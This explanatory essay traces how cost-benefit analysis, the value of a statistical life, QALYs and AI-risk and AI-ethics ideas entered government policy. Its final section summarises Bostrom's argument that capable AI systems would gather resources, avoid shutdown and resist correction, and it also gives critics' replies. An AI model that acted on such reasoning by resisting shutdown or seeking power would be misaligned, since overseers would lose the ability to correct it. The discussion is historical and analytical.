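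The US Congress wrote a similar comparison into the Flood Control Act of 1936. The federal government could take part in a flood project only if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the costs. Three years later, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks supplied a justification. Under the *Kaldor-Hicks test*, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. A dam passes the test if it is worth $60 million to farmers downstream and costs the families it displaces $40 million.

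The obvious objection is that compensation doesn't help the displaced families if nobody pays it. How much people would pay also depends on how much they have, so the test gives less weight to poor people's interests. Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 that the test can also approve a change and then approve reversing it. Defenders reply that gains and losses should roughly even out over many projects, and that taxes are a better way to help the poor. The first reply is a guess about the facts, and it fails if the same people keep losing.

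The White House requires cost-benefit analysis for tax rules too, but the method fits them poorly. Speck (2026), in *Leiserson & Bryant*, quotes two tax researchers who want to exempt tax rules because the required analysis often gives no useful guidance. A tax payment counts as a cost to one party and an equal gain to another, so it cancels out of the total, even when the whole purpose of the rule is to move that money.

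### What a small risk is worth

Safety rules prevent deaths, but for a long time economists had no good way to value that benefit. Early methods mostly used the dead person's lost earnings. Resources' *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* points out that this left out people who weren't in the labour force and ignored how much people would pay to be safer.

*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the concept to an embarrassing episode in military planning. In 1949 the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to design a nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers. It recommended overwhelming the Soviet defences with large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. The calculation gave no weight to the crews' lives, which infuriated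 Air Force commanders, many of whom were former pilots. RAND's economists then began working on how to count lives, a problem that later attracted the economist Thomas Schelling.

In a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, Schelling proposed asking what people would pay for a slightly smaller risk of death, instead of what a life is worth. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. On average, one of them would have died. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that death, and this is the *value of a statistical life*:

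$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10,000,000

The figure applies only to small risks. Someone who takes a slightly dangerous job for an extra $1,000 a year would not agree to certain death for $10 million.

The philosopher John Broome objected in 1978 that if a project will kill somebody, it shouldn't matter that we don't yet know who. If we did know, no sum of money would compensate that person, so the project would fail the Kaldor-Hicks test. The usual reply is that officials don't know who will die, and that people accept small risks for money whenever they choose a job or a car. This reply is reasonable when a risk is spread thinly over a whole country, but weaker when anyone can predict that most of the deaths will be in one town.

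Wealthier people will also pay more for safety, so agencies normally use one average figure for everybody. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) backed down after an outcry over its use of a lower figure for elderly people, who have fewer years left to lose.

### From Reagan's order to the rules in force

In February 1981 President Reagan signed Executive Order 12291, which told agencies, as far as the law allowed, to issue a regulation only if its benefits outweighed its costs. This gave an agency that wanted to regulate a deadly hazard a strong reason to assign a dollar value to the deaths the regulation would prevent.

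An early test of an order meant to restrain regulation was a rule requiring employers to label dangerous chemicals. The workplace safety agency thought the rule was worth its cost, but the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) disagreed. According to Marketplace (2019), the economist Kip Viscusi settled the dispute using Schelling's idea. He estimated the value of a statistical life from the extra pay workers get for riskier jobs. His figure was much higher than the lost earnings the safety agency had counted, and it raised the benefits above the costs. The agency issued the rule in 1983.

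Agencies chose their own figures for the value of a life. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a study for the federal advisory body ACUS, found that they were converging on $1 million to $2 million, although EPA staff had used figures from $400,000 to $7 million. Some agencies refused to name a figure, but the study noted that anyone could work out what they implicitly paid per life by dividing a rule's cost by the number of deaths it would prevent.

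President Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866. It requires benefits to "justify" costs rather than outweigh them, which leaves room for fairness and for effects that are hard to measure. In 2003, OMB issued Circular A-4, a manual for the analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* reports that the manual mentions academic estimates of $1 million to $10 million for a statistical life without choosing one, and says the figure shouldn't vary with age. The Department of Transportation now uses more than $13 million.

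In November 2023, the Biden administration rewrote the manual, replacing the old discount rates for future benefits, 3 and 7 percent a year, with a main rate of 2 percent. A benefit of $1 million in fifty years is worth about $34,000 today at 7 percent, $228,000 at 3 percent and $372,000 at 2 percent, so the change mattered a great deal for long-term problems such as climate change.

The new version also allowed agencies to give more weight to a dollar that went to a poorer person. By OMB's estimate of how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises, a dollar for someone on half the median income could count about 2.6 times as much as a dollar for someone on the median. Under Bernoulli's logarithm, it would count twice as much. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could use such weights and that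 the weights correct a bias against people with low incomes. Others disliked the new version, and *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) found several parts of it that seemed to contradict each other.

*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025. OMB withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, dates the withdrawal to January, when President Trump ordered it. OMB had also rewritten a companion manual on government spending in 2023, and that version was still in place when Robinson wrote.

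The rules in force in late 2026 are therefore Clinton's order, with later amendments, and the 2003 manual. Cordes (2026) calls the manual a durable framework that has served six administrations. Agencies' practice under the manual has changed more than its text. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two major air pollutants. Zhang (2026), in *EPA Will No Longer Consider Lives Saved in Pollution Rules*, describes this as counting only the cost to business. The agency said it would still consider health, but a benefit with no dollar value adds nothing to the total. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, complains more generally that agencies overlook key benefits of the rules they are repealing.

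### Which parts depend on the theory

| Official practice | Does it depend on expected utility theory? |
|---|---|
| Adding up what people would pay | No, this comes from Dupuit and the Kaldor-Hicks test |
| Averaging uncertain costs and benefits | No, agencies average the money rather than its utility |
| Measuring the value of a statistical life | No, it takes only wage data and a division |
| Applying that value to a different kind of risk | Partly, the theory predicts how the value changes with income and with the size of the risk |
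| Counting a dollar for more if it goes to a poor person | Partly, it uses Bernoulli's idea about wealth but not his rule for gambles |
| Adding an allowance for people's dislike of risk | Yes, but agencies rarely do this |

When agencies average money, they use the rule that Bernoulli rejected, though it is easier to defend for a government than for a poor man with a lottery ticket. Bernoulli said the old rule was nearly right when the stakes were tiny compared with a person's wealth. In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved a version of this for public projects, showing that if millions of taxpayers share a risk, each one's share is too small for the curve of utility to matter. The argument doesn't cover losses that fall on a few people, or a catastrophe large enough to impoverish everyone. The 1944 theorem has a more direct official use in health economics, where researchers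 use gambles to measure how bad an illness is.

### Allais and Ellsberg

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known objection to the theory in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random. The prizes are in millions of dollars:

| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
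|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because they don't want to risk losing a certain fortune. They also prefer D to C, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. But A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, and on those tickets A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Under independence, anyone who prefers A to B must therefore also prefer C to D. No choice of utilities allows someone to prefer both A to B and D to C, because the first preference requires 0.11 × u(100) to be greater than 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second requires it to be less.

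In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND, found a problem for Savage's probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 white or yellow balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than white, which suggests they think there are fewer than 30 white balls. But they would also rather bet on "white or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think there are more than 30.

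Savage himself had made Allais's choices when he first saw the problem, but on reflection he decided that he had made a mistake and changed one of them. He and the economist Jacob Marschak held that the theory describes how people should choose, so it doesn't matter that they often choose differently, especially in contrived and unfamiliar cases (summarized in HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility*). This defense works if people agree that they were wrong once someone explains how their choices conflict with the theory, but some don't.

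The philosopher Lara Buchak accepts Allais's choices as rational, and her theory allows them by adding a separate measure of a person's attitude to risk. Others keep expected utility theory and redescribe the prizes. They argue that getting nothing after turning down a certain $100 million is worse than just getting nothing, because of the regret. Broome warned that anyone could excuse any choice by redescribing the outcomes this way, so he proposed allowing a redescription only when it picks out a difference that justifies the preference. Expected utility is still the prevailing theory, according to the encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but it has several serious rivals.

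Officials went ahead anyway, mainly because the dispute hardly affected their work. An agency that averages dollars ignores people's attitudes to risk, so it doesn't need a correct theory of them. Workers who choose as Allais described still get extra pay for dangerous jobs, which economists can measure. The objection does matter when agencies use a figure based on that pay in other settings, because people may pay more to eliminate a risk than to reduce a larger one by the same amount. Presidents also wanted a way to control agencies and settle arguments between them, and no rival theory provided one as simple to apply.

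Ellsberg's problem is harder to ignore, because regulators often don't know the probabilities. In these cases, the 2003 manual calls for showing how the result changes under different assumptions. That may be good enough for a rule on chemical labels, but for climate change, some economists want governments to stop maximizing expected utility and lean towards caution.

### How long did it take?

| Start date | Endpoint | Lag |
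|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli, 1738 | Reagan's order, 1981 | 243 years |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern, 1944 | Reagan's order, 1981 | 37 years |
| Schelling, 1968 | Reagan's order, 1981 | 13 years |
| Schelling, 1968 | Chemical labelling rule, 1983 | 15 years |
| Bernoulli, 1738 | Weights for poorer people in Circular A-4, 2023 | 285 years |

The first two lags are misleading because Reagan's order adopted a comparison of costs and benefits that Congress had already used for dams in 1936. That comparison did not depend on Bernoulli's work. If official adoption means a general requirement that American regulators maximize expected utility, the 1944 theory has still not been adopted after 82 years. The 285-year lag does end with a rule that used Bernoulli's idea, but the rule lasted only fifteen months, and the British Treasury had allowed similar weights since 2003.

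Language may explain some of the delay before 1944. Bernoulli wrote in Latin, and the first German translation appeared in 1896 and the first English one in 1954. But some economists knew his idea well before then, and *The Origins of Expected Utility Theory* (Lengwiler, 2008) describes the field as surprisingly slow to see how it could use the idea.

The fifteen years from Schelling's essay to the labelling rule is the best supported of these lags, because Viscusi used Schelling's method and the method changed the result. Schelling also had the advantage of answering a question officials were already asking. In 1950, eighteen years before he published, the Air Force had wanted RAND to count its pilots' lives.

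## How did quality-adjusted life years come to decide which treatments are funded?

A health service with a fixed budget has to compare treatments that do very different things. A heart transplant adds years to a patient's life, while a new hip mostly relieves pain. *Quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, put both on one scale by multiplying the years a patient lives by a weight for how good their health is during those years. The weight is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) compares what new treatments cost per QALY when it decides which ones the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for.

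Suppose a drug gives a patient two extra years of life at a quality-of-life weight of 0.7 and raises the weight by 0.1 during the four years they would have lived anyway. The patient gains 2 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.8 QALYs. If the drug costs £30,000 more than the current treatment, each QALY gained costs about £16,700, and someone still has to decide whether that is a good price.

### Where the weights come from

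Researchers get the weights by asking people to make imaginary choices. Whitehead and Ali (2010), in *Health outcomes in economic evaluation*, describe the two main methods. In one, the *time trade-off*, you might choose between ten years with diabetes and a shorter life in full health. The researcher varies the length of the shorter life until you find the two options equally good. If that happens at eight years, the weight for diabetes is 8/10, or 0.8.

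In a *standard gamble*, you choose between staying ill for certain and taking a treatment that will either cure you completely or kill you. If the two options seem equally good to you when the risk of death is 30 percent, the weight of your illness is 0.7, because the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's way of measuring utility, with full health as the best outcome and death as the worst.

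Asking every patient such questions would be slow and sometimes cruel, so most trials use a short questionnaire instead. The most common one, the EQ-5D, originally offered three answers on each of five topics: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety. That makes 243 possible health states. Researchers calculated a weight for each state from time trade-offs by about 3,000 British adults, who rated some states as worse than death.

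The weights mostly reflect what the public imagines illness is like. Patients often rate their own condition higher than the public does, partly because they adapt to it. Defenders of the public's weights reply that taxpayers fund the service, and that patients have a reason to exaggerate the benefits of a drug they want.

Multiplying years by a weight also assumes a lot about what people want. In 1980, when researchers had already been calculating QALYs for a decade, Joseph Pliskin and two colleagues worked out the conditions under which someone who maximizes expected utility would value health this way. One condition is that people neither seek nor avoid risk with years of life, so that an even chance of 25 years or 1 year is as good to them as 13 years for certain. Another is that they would give up the same fraction of their remaining life for a cure however long they had left. *Annexe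 3* (2020), a review for the British government, reports that experiments contradict both conditions.

### From fallout shelters to hip replacements

American analysts first applied cost-effectiveness analysis to health in the early 1960s, according to *The QALY at 50* (Spencer, Rivero-Arias and colleagues, 2022). They compared fallout shelter designs by dividing the cost of each by the number of people it would save in a nuclear war, without considering how well the survivors would live.

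Kidney disease made that omission harder to ignore, because dialysis and a transplant both keep patients alive, but dialysis requires them to spend hours on a machine. In 1968 the economist Herbert Klarman and two colleagues counted a year with a transplant as worth about 25 percent more than a year on dialysis, though they had no data to support that figure.

Two studies published in 1970 showed how to replace such guesses with measurements. George Torrance, a doctoral student in Ontario, used standard gambles and invented the time trade-off. In New York, Sol Fanshel, an engineer, and James Bush, a public health doctor, proposed their own health index. Health officials had commissioned both projects, so the idea had potential users from the start. In 1977 Milton Weinstein and William Stason recommended QALYs to doctors as the standard outcome for cost-effectiveness studies. But uptake was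 slow, which frustrated Bush greatly, according to his obituary.

*Quantifying life* (MacKillop and Sheard, 2018) draws on government files and interviews with 44 people, mostly academics and civil servants, to trace how Britain developed its own version. The psychiatrist Rachel Rosser and her husband, Vincent Watts, began scoring hospital patients' health in the early 1970s. At one stage they used the compensation people received for injuries to judge how bad each condition was. Nobody else could interpret their scale, which ran up to 497.

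Alan Williams, an economist at the University of York, started working with Rosser in the mid-1970s. By 1982 he had proposed a scale from 0 to 1 and combined it with life expectancy. Two years later, doctors at a conference on heart bypass surgery asked him how an economist would tell whether they were doing too much of it. He answered in the *British Medical Journal* in 1985 with a table that ranked bypasses against other uses of the money, including hip replacements and doctors' advice to stop smoking.

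A BBC programme the following year showed how stark such comparisons could be. A fictional health authority had £200,000 to spend:

| Use of the £200,000 | QALYs gained | Cost of each QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney dialysis | 10 | £20,000 |
| Hip replacements | 266 | £752 |
| Anti-smoking messages | 1,197 | £167 |

Williams did more than anyone to get the idea used outside academic journals, and everyone MacKillop and Sheard interviewed called him crucial. He had spent two years at the Treasury in the 1960s and knew how officials worked. He also had allies in the health department, whose economists helped with the cost figures in his 1985 article and commissioned further studies. Clive Smee, later the department's chief economist, recalled that for a long time the economists kept this work "partly hidden from ministers".

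In 1986 a government committee used the cost per QALY in recommending breast cancer screening, but some of the people interviewed thought ministers had already decided to introduce it.

From 1991, regional committees in England used QALYs to advise health authorities on new treatments. The committees had no national authority, so whether a patient could get a drug still depended partly on where they lived. The government set up NICE in 1999 to end this "postcode lottery".

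| Start date | Lag to the founding of NICE, 1999 |
|---|---|
| Klarman and colleagues, 1968 | 31 years |
| Torrance; Fanshel and Bush, 1970 | 29 years |
| Weinstein and Stason, 1977 | 22 years |
| Williams, 1985 | 14 years |

The best start date is 1970, because health economists still use the methods from that year, whereas Klarman's figure was a guess. The lag is three years longer if official adoption means a binding rule, because until 2002 the NHS did not have to fund the treatments NICE recommended.

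None of these pioneers was a philosopher. Philosophers' main contribution was criticism, and it arrived after the measure already worked well enough to use.

### The charge of discrimination

The philosopher John Harris made the best-known objection to QALYs in 1987. Suppose two people will die without treatment and would each live ten more years with it. One would be in full health, and the other has a permanent disability that gives each year a weight of 0.6. Treating the first gains ten QALYs and treating the second gains six, so a hospital that can treat only one and wants the most QALYs will let the disabled person die. Harris thought this punished people twice, since those who already had the misfortune of a disability would also lose the treatment because of it. He held that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim, however long or healthy their future is likely to be.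 He also objected that QALYs put older people at a disadvantage, because saving a young person usually gains more years.

Peter Singer and three colleagues replied in 1995 with a thought experiment in which self-interested people choose a rule for the health service without knowing whether they will be disabled. They argued that such people would choose to maximize QALYs, because that gives each of them the best prospects on average. The argument works only if average prospects are all they care about. More cautious people might accept somewhat worse average prospects in return for a guarantee that nobody would rank their life below someone else's.

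A more practical reply is that NICE compares treatments, not patients. If it approves a drug for heart attacks, disabled patients get the drug too. That answers Harris's example, but it doesn't resolve the problem for drugs that treat disabling conditions. An extra year for someone with muscular dystrophy counts for less than an extra year for someone who is otherwise healthy, so a drug that extends life with muscular dystrophy has to be cheaper to be approved.

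The obvious remedy, counting every extra year as a full year whatever the patient's health, would give life with a disability a weight of 1, so preventing or curing the disability would add no QALYs. Health economists call this the QALY trap. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a private American body that assesses drug prices, tries to avoid it by reporting a second figure alongside the QALY. This figure gives all extra years of life the same weight and uses quality weights only for improvements in health during the years a patient would have lived anyway. But a drug that gives patients five years in severe pain then scores as well as one that gives them five comfortable years, though the patients would surely prefer the second.

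The charge about age is weaker. Five healthy years count the same at 80 as at 30, and older people lose out only when they have fewer years to gain. Williams thought the measure should favour the young even more, because people who reach old age have already had a "fair innings". Whitehead and Ali report that most of the public would give extra weight to children, as well as to severely ill and poorer people. So many people who accept putting a number on health still object to treating every QALY alike.

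### Severity weights

NICE has always considered other factors besides the cost per QALY. In 2009, after an outcry over cancer drugs it had refused, it began giving up to about 1.7 times the usual weight to treatments that added at least three months to the lives of people with less than two years to live. Studies of British opinion mostly found no support for this extra weight, according to OHE, a health economics institute that the drug industry founded.

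In 2022 NICE replaced this rule with one based on severity. Its committees estimate how many QALYs patients will lose under current treatment, compared with other people of the same age and sex. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, give the cut-offs:

| QALYs lost | Share of expected QALYs lost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Under 85% | 1 |
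| 12 to under 18 | 85% to under 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

Patients qualify through whichever column gives the higher weight. A 20-year-old who would normally expect 22 QALYs but will get only 9 has lost 13, enough for a weight of 1.2. A 70-year-old who would expect 8 and will get 1 has lost only 7, but that is 87.5 percent of the total, so the weight is also 1.2. Without the second column, hardly anyone over about 62 could qualify, because people that age would normally expect fewer than 12 more QALYs.

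These weights partly answer Harris's objection. If a disabling condition is severe enough for the top weight, an extra year at a quality of life of 0.5 counts as 0.85 QALYs, much closer to the 1 QALY for a healthy person's year.

But NICE chose the numbers to keep the average weight, and therefore roughly the cost to the NHS, the same, rather than deriving them from an ethical theory. Wailoo and colleagues, some of whom work for NICE, found that the average did stay about the same, at 1.116 across the earlier decisions and 1.125 under the new rule. A survey in OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* found that the public would start giving priority at a much lower level of severity than NICE does.

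### Oregon, Washington and Berlin

Oregon tried to use QALYs nine years before NICE existed. In 1989 the state decided to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans, to more people by covering fewer treatments. A commission ranked about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost-effectiveness, with quality weights based partly on a telephone survey. The draft list of 1990 put capping a tooth above surgery for appendicitis. Capping a tooth does little good, but it is so cheap that the combined benefit of capping many teeth for the price of one operation outweighed the benefit of saving a life.

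The commission dropped the formula, sorted treatments into broad categories and moved many items by hand. The federal government still rejected the plan in 1992. It objected that the survey answers undervalued life with a disability, so using them would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the quality-of-life ratings and got its approval in 1993.

Congress went further in the health reform law of March 2010. It barred a new federal research institute from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to recommend treatments, and barred Medicare, the programme for older people, from using one to decide what to cover. The ban, now in the U.S. Code, extends to any similar measure "that discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability", but researchers may still calculate QALYs.

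In February 2024 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208, along party lines, to extend the ban to all federal health programmes, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of ‘quality-adjusted life years’*. The bill died in the Senate, and its supporters introduced another in June 2025. Harris's objection has had more success in American law than the measure he was criticizing, although disability groups had their own reasons for raising it and legislators may never have read him.

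Germany built a system that doesn't need QALYs, though it didn't ban them. Since 2011, a committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers has judged whether each new drug is better than the standard treatment for the same disease, and by how much. The manufacturer and the insurers then negotiate a price on that basis. Nobody has to compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement, which avoids most of the ethical dispute. But it also leaves Germans with no common measure for noticing when the same money would do far more good for other patients.

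### The threshold after 2026

For about twenty years, NICE normally approved treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000. A drug that costs £33,000 per QALY would previously have needed special arguments in its favour but now falls within the normal range. For very rare diseases, NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000.

The British government agreed to the change in December 2025 as part of a trade deal, in return for tariff-free exports of medicines to the United States for at least three years. The change was not based on new research into the value of health. Ministers also gained the power to set the threshold. OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* says elected politicians should arguably have this power, but asks whether any evidence supported the new figures.

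The effect on approvals should be small. NICE already recommends 91 percent of the treatments it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects to approve three to five more. It still rejects some treatments as poor value. In draft guidance in September 2026, it rejected lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, at the manufacturer's price, even though it accepted that the drug works better than daily pills (Bone (2026), in *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use*).

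By August 2026 NICE had also replaced the EQ-5D weights, which dated from the early 1990s, with new ones from a version of the questionnaire that offers five answers per topic. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns that drugs that improve patients' lives without extending them may now be less likely to pass NICE's assessment.

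The industry also welcomes the higher threshold, and its association estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). That figure doesn't count the patients who lose out because the NHS has to pay for new drugs from its existing budget, usually without anyone knowing which services will shrink. Economists at York estimated in 2015 that the NHS gained a QALY for every £13,000 or so it spent on its existing services. Others dispute the estimate, but if it is even roughly right, funding a drug at the top of the new range deprives other patients of more health than the drug provides, even after allowing for inflation.

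## How fast did ideas about AI risk and AI ethics reach governments?

Governments that regulate AI draw on two sets of ideas with mostly separate histories. One is about *loss of control*, the possibility that people will build AI systems capable enough to resist correction and be unable to stop them from doing harm. The other is about fairness, transparency and accountability in systems that already help decide who gets a job, a loan or bail. Governments ignored the first set for decades, then took it up suddenly. Parts of the second were law by the 1970s, long before anyone talked about AI ethics.

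### Loss of control before 2022

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022) quotes Wiener's 1950 warning that a group of people could use such machines to control everyone else. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener described a danger from the machine itself. He argued that if people start a machine that works too fast for them to interfere, they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. One of his examples was a program that had learned to beat its designer, Arthur Samuel, at draughts.

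Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmer's intentions. But Wiener's argument didn't depend on the machine having a will, because a machine that does exactly as instructed is still dangerous if the instructions are wrong.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a former Bletchley Park codebreaker, added an argument about speed. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design an even better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point.

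No government in 1965 had such a machine to regulate. Forecasts from the time also proved wrong. Müller quotes the economist Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Roughly, it goes as follows.

1. A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.
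2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve after being switched off. Systems with very different goals would therefore have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown.
3. A system far more capable than people would probably succeed at both.
4. If its goal were even slightly wrong, people might never get the chance to correct it.

Critics point out that the first step is about what is possible, not what is likely. They say that systems that learn from human writing may pick up human values along with knowledge, and that if AI improves gradually, people can find and fix mistakes in weaker systems first. Defenders reply that a system can understand what people want without having that as its goal, and that some faults may stay hidden until the system is powerful enough to act on them.

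Officials knew about the argument fairly early. A White House report of October 2016 discussed Good's intelligence explosion and concluded that such long-term worries should have little effect on current policy. In September 2021 the British government said in its AI strategy that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously, but no regulation followed.

### Five months in 2023

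OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A British policy paper in March 2023 mentioned existential risk only in passing. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected AI researchers, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

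About a week later the British government announced a summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. The declaration warned of possible catastrophic harm, including from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is close to what Wiener had written 63 years earlier. Britain and the United States also set up government AI safety institutes to test advanced models.

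| Start date | Endpoint | Lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 58 years | How long the idea existed, mostly with no machines it could apply to |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 9 years | Time from a full statement of the argument to international recognition |
| Bostrom, 2014 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 10 years | Time to a binding law |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 5 months | How fast governments responded to a public warning |

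Good's article is a legitimate starting point, because Bostrom and others drew on it. But the 58-year figure overstates how slowly governments listened, since they had nothing to decide for most of that time. The nine-year figure understates the delay because it ignores the work Bostrom built on. The extinction statement contained no new argument, so the five-month figure measures how long officials took to respond to its famous signatories. Ten years is probably the most useful figure, because the Bletchley declaration was not binding.

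None of these lags ends in expert acceptance. When governments responded, many experts took the risk seriously, but experts had reached no consensus on it. Late in 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more, depending on how the question was worded. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thought the worry was absurd.

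### Fairness, transparency and accountability

The ethics of computing began with rules for people who worked with computers. The Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional body, adopted guidelines for its members in 1966. Müller also describes a 1968 essay in which the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker asked how people could stay free from "the control of anonymous powers" in a computerized world and called for scientists to take something like a doctor's oath.

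Legislation and enforcement on automated decisions both began before 1996, when Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published what became the standard academic account of bias in computer systems. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on a computer-generated profile. In 1988 Britain's racial equality commission found that a London medical school's admissions program had been marking down women and applicants with non-European names because it copied the school's own earlier decisions.

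AI ethics became popular after a series of scandals. In 2016, for example, the news organization ProPublica reported on a program that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who didn't go on to reoffend, the program had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. Green (2021), in his introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action*, cites a count of 36 prominent documents on AI principles. Two dated from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. Most covered fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency.

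One company's principles, quoted by Green, state that "AI systems should treat all people fairly." The courtroom program shows how much this leaves undecided. Its maker replied to ProPublica that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 100 | 100 |
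| Labelled high-risk | 50, of whom 40 reoffend | 20, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Labelled low-risk | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 10 of the 50 who don't reoffend (20%) | 4 of the 68 who don't reoffend (6%) |

A high-risk label means an 80 percent chance of reoffending in both groups, and a low-risk label means 20 percent. Yet people in group A who won't reoffend are over three times as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in the other group. Computer scientists soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can give its labels the same meaning in both groups and also make each kind of mistake equally often in both. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and that choice is missing from almost all the principles documents.

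In May 2019 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and several other governments endorsed principles calling for AI to be fair, transparent, secure and accountable. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission had published guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and non-discrimination. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU published the final text in July 2024. The Act cites the guidelines in its preamble and makes most of the seven requirements legal duties for high-risk systems.

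| Start date | Endpoint | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| American computing guidelines, 1966 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 58 years |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 28 years |
| EU expert group, 2019 | EU AI Act, 2024 | 5 years |

The first lag is the same length as the one from Good to Bletchley, but this is a coincidence. It overstates the delay, because the 1966 guidelines were about how professionals should behave and had little to do with biased software. The five-year lag mostly reflects how quickly the EU could legislate on advice it had asked for. For the idea that software can discriminate, 28 years is the fairest figure, although the French law had put a related idea into force 18 years before that period began.

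### What sped things up after 2022?

The Commission proposed the AI Act's fairness rules nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't explain them. It is the obvious explanation for the events of 2023, and the timing fits. It also affected the rest of the Act. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) notes that the 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, and that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added one later. But work on general-purpose AI had started before ChatGPT. The Council agreed on its first provisions on 6 December 2022, only six days after ChatGPT's release, so they can't have been a response to it.

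Warnings from prominent scientists probably weren't enough by themselves to make governments act. Thousands of people, including Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers, signed an open letter in January 2015 calling for research on keeping AI beneficial. It helped raise money for that research, but no government passed a law in response. The 2023 warnings reached politicians who had tried the technology themselves.

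Funded policy groups gave officials people to consult. Philanthropists worried about AI risk had been paying for research since the mid-2010s, and by 2023 they were also funding fellowships that placed advisers in congressional offices. This may explain why staff knew the arguments about AI risk. Much of that effort went to Congress, but Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, while the EU has.

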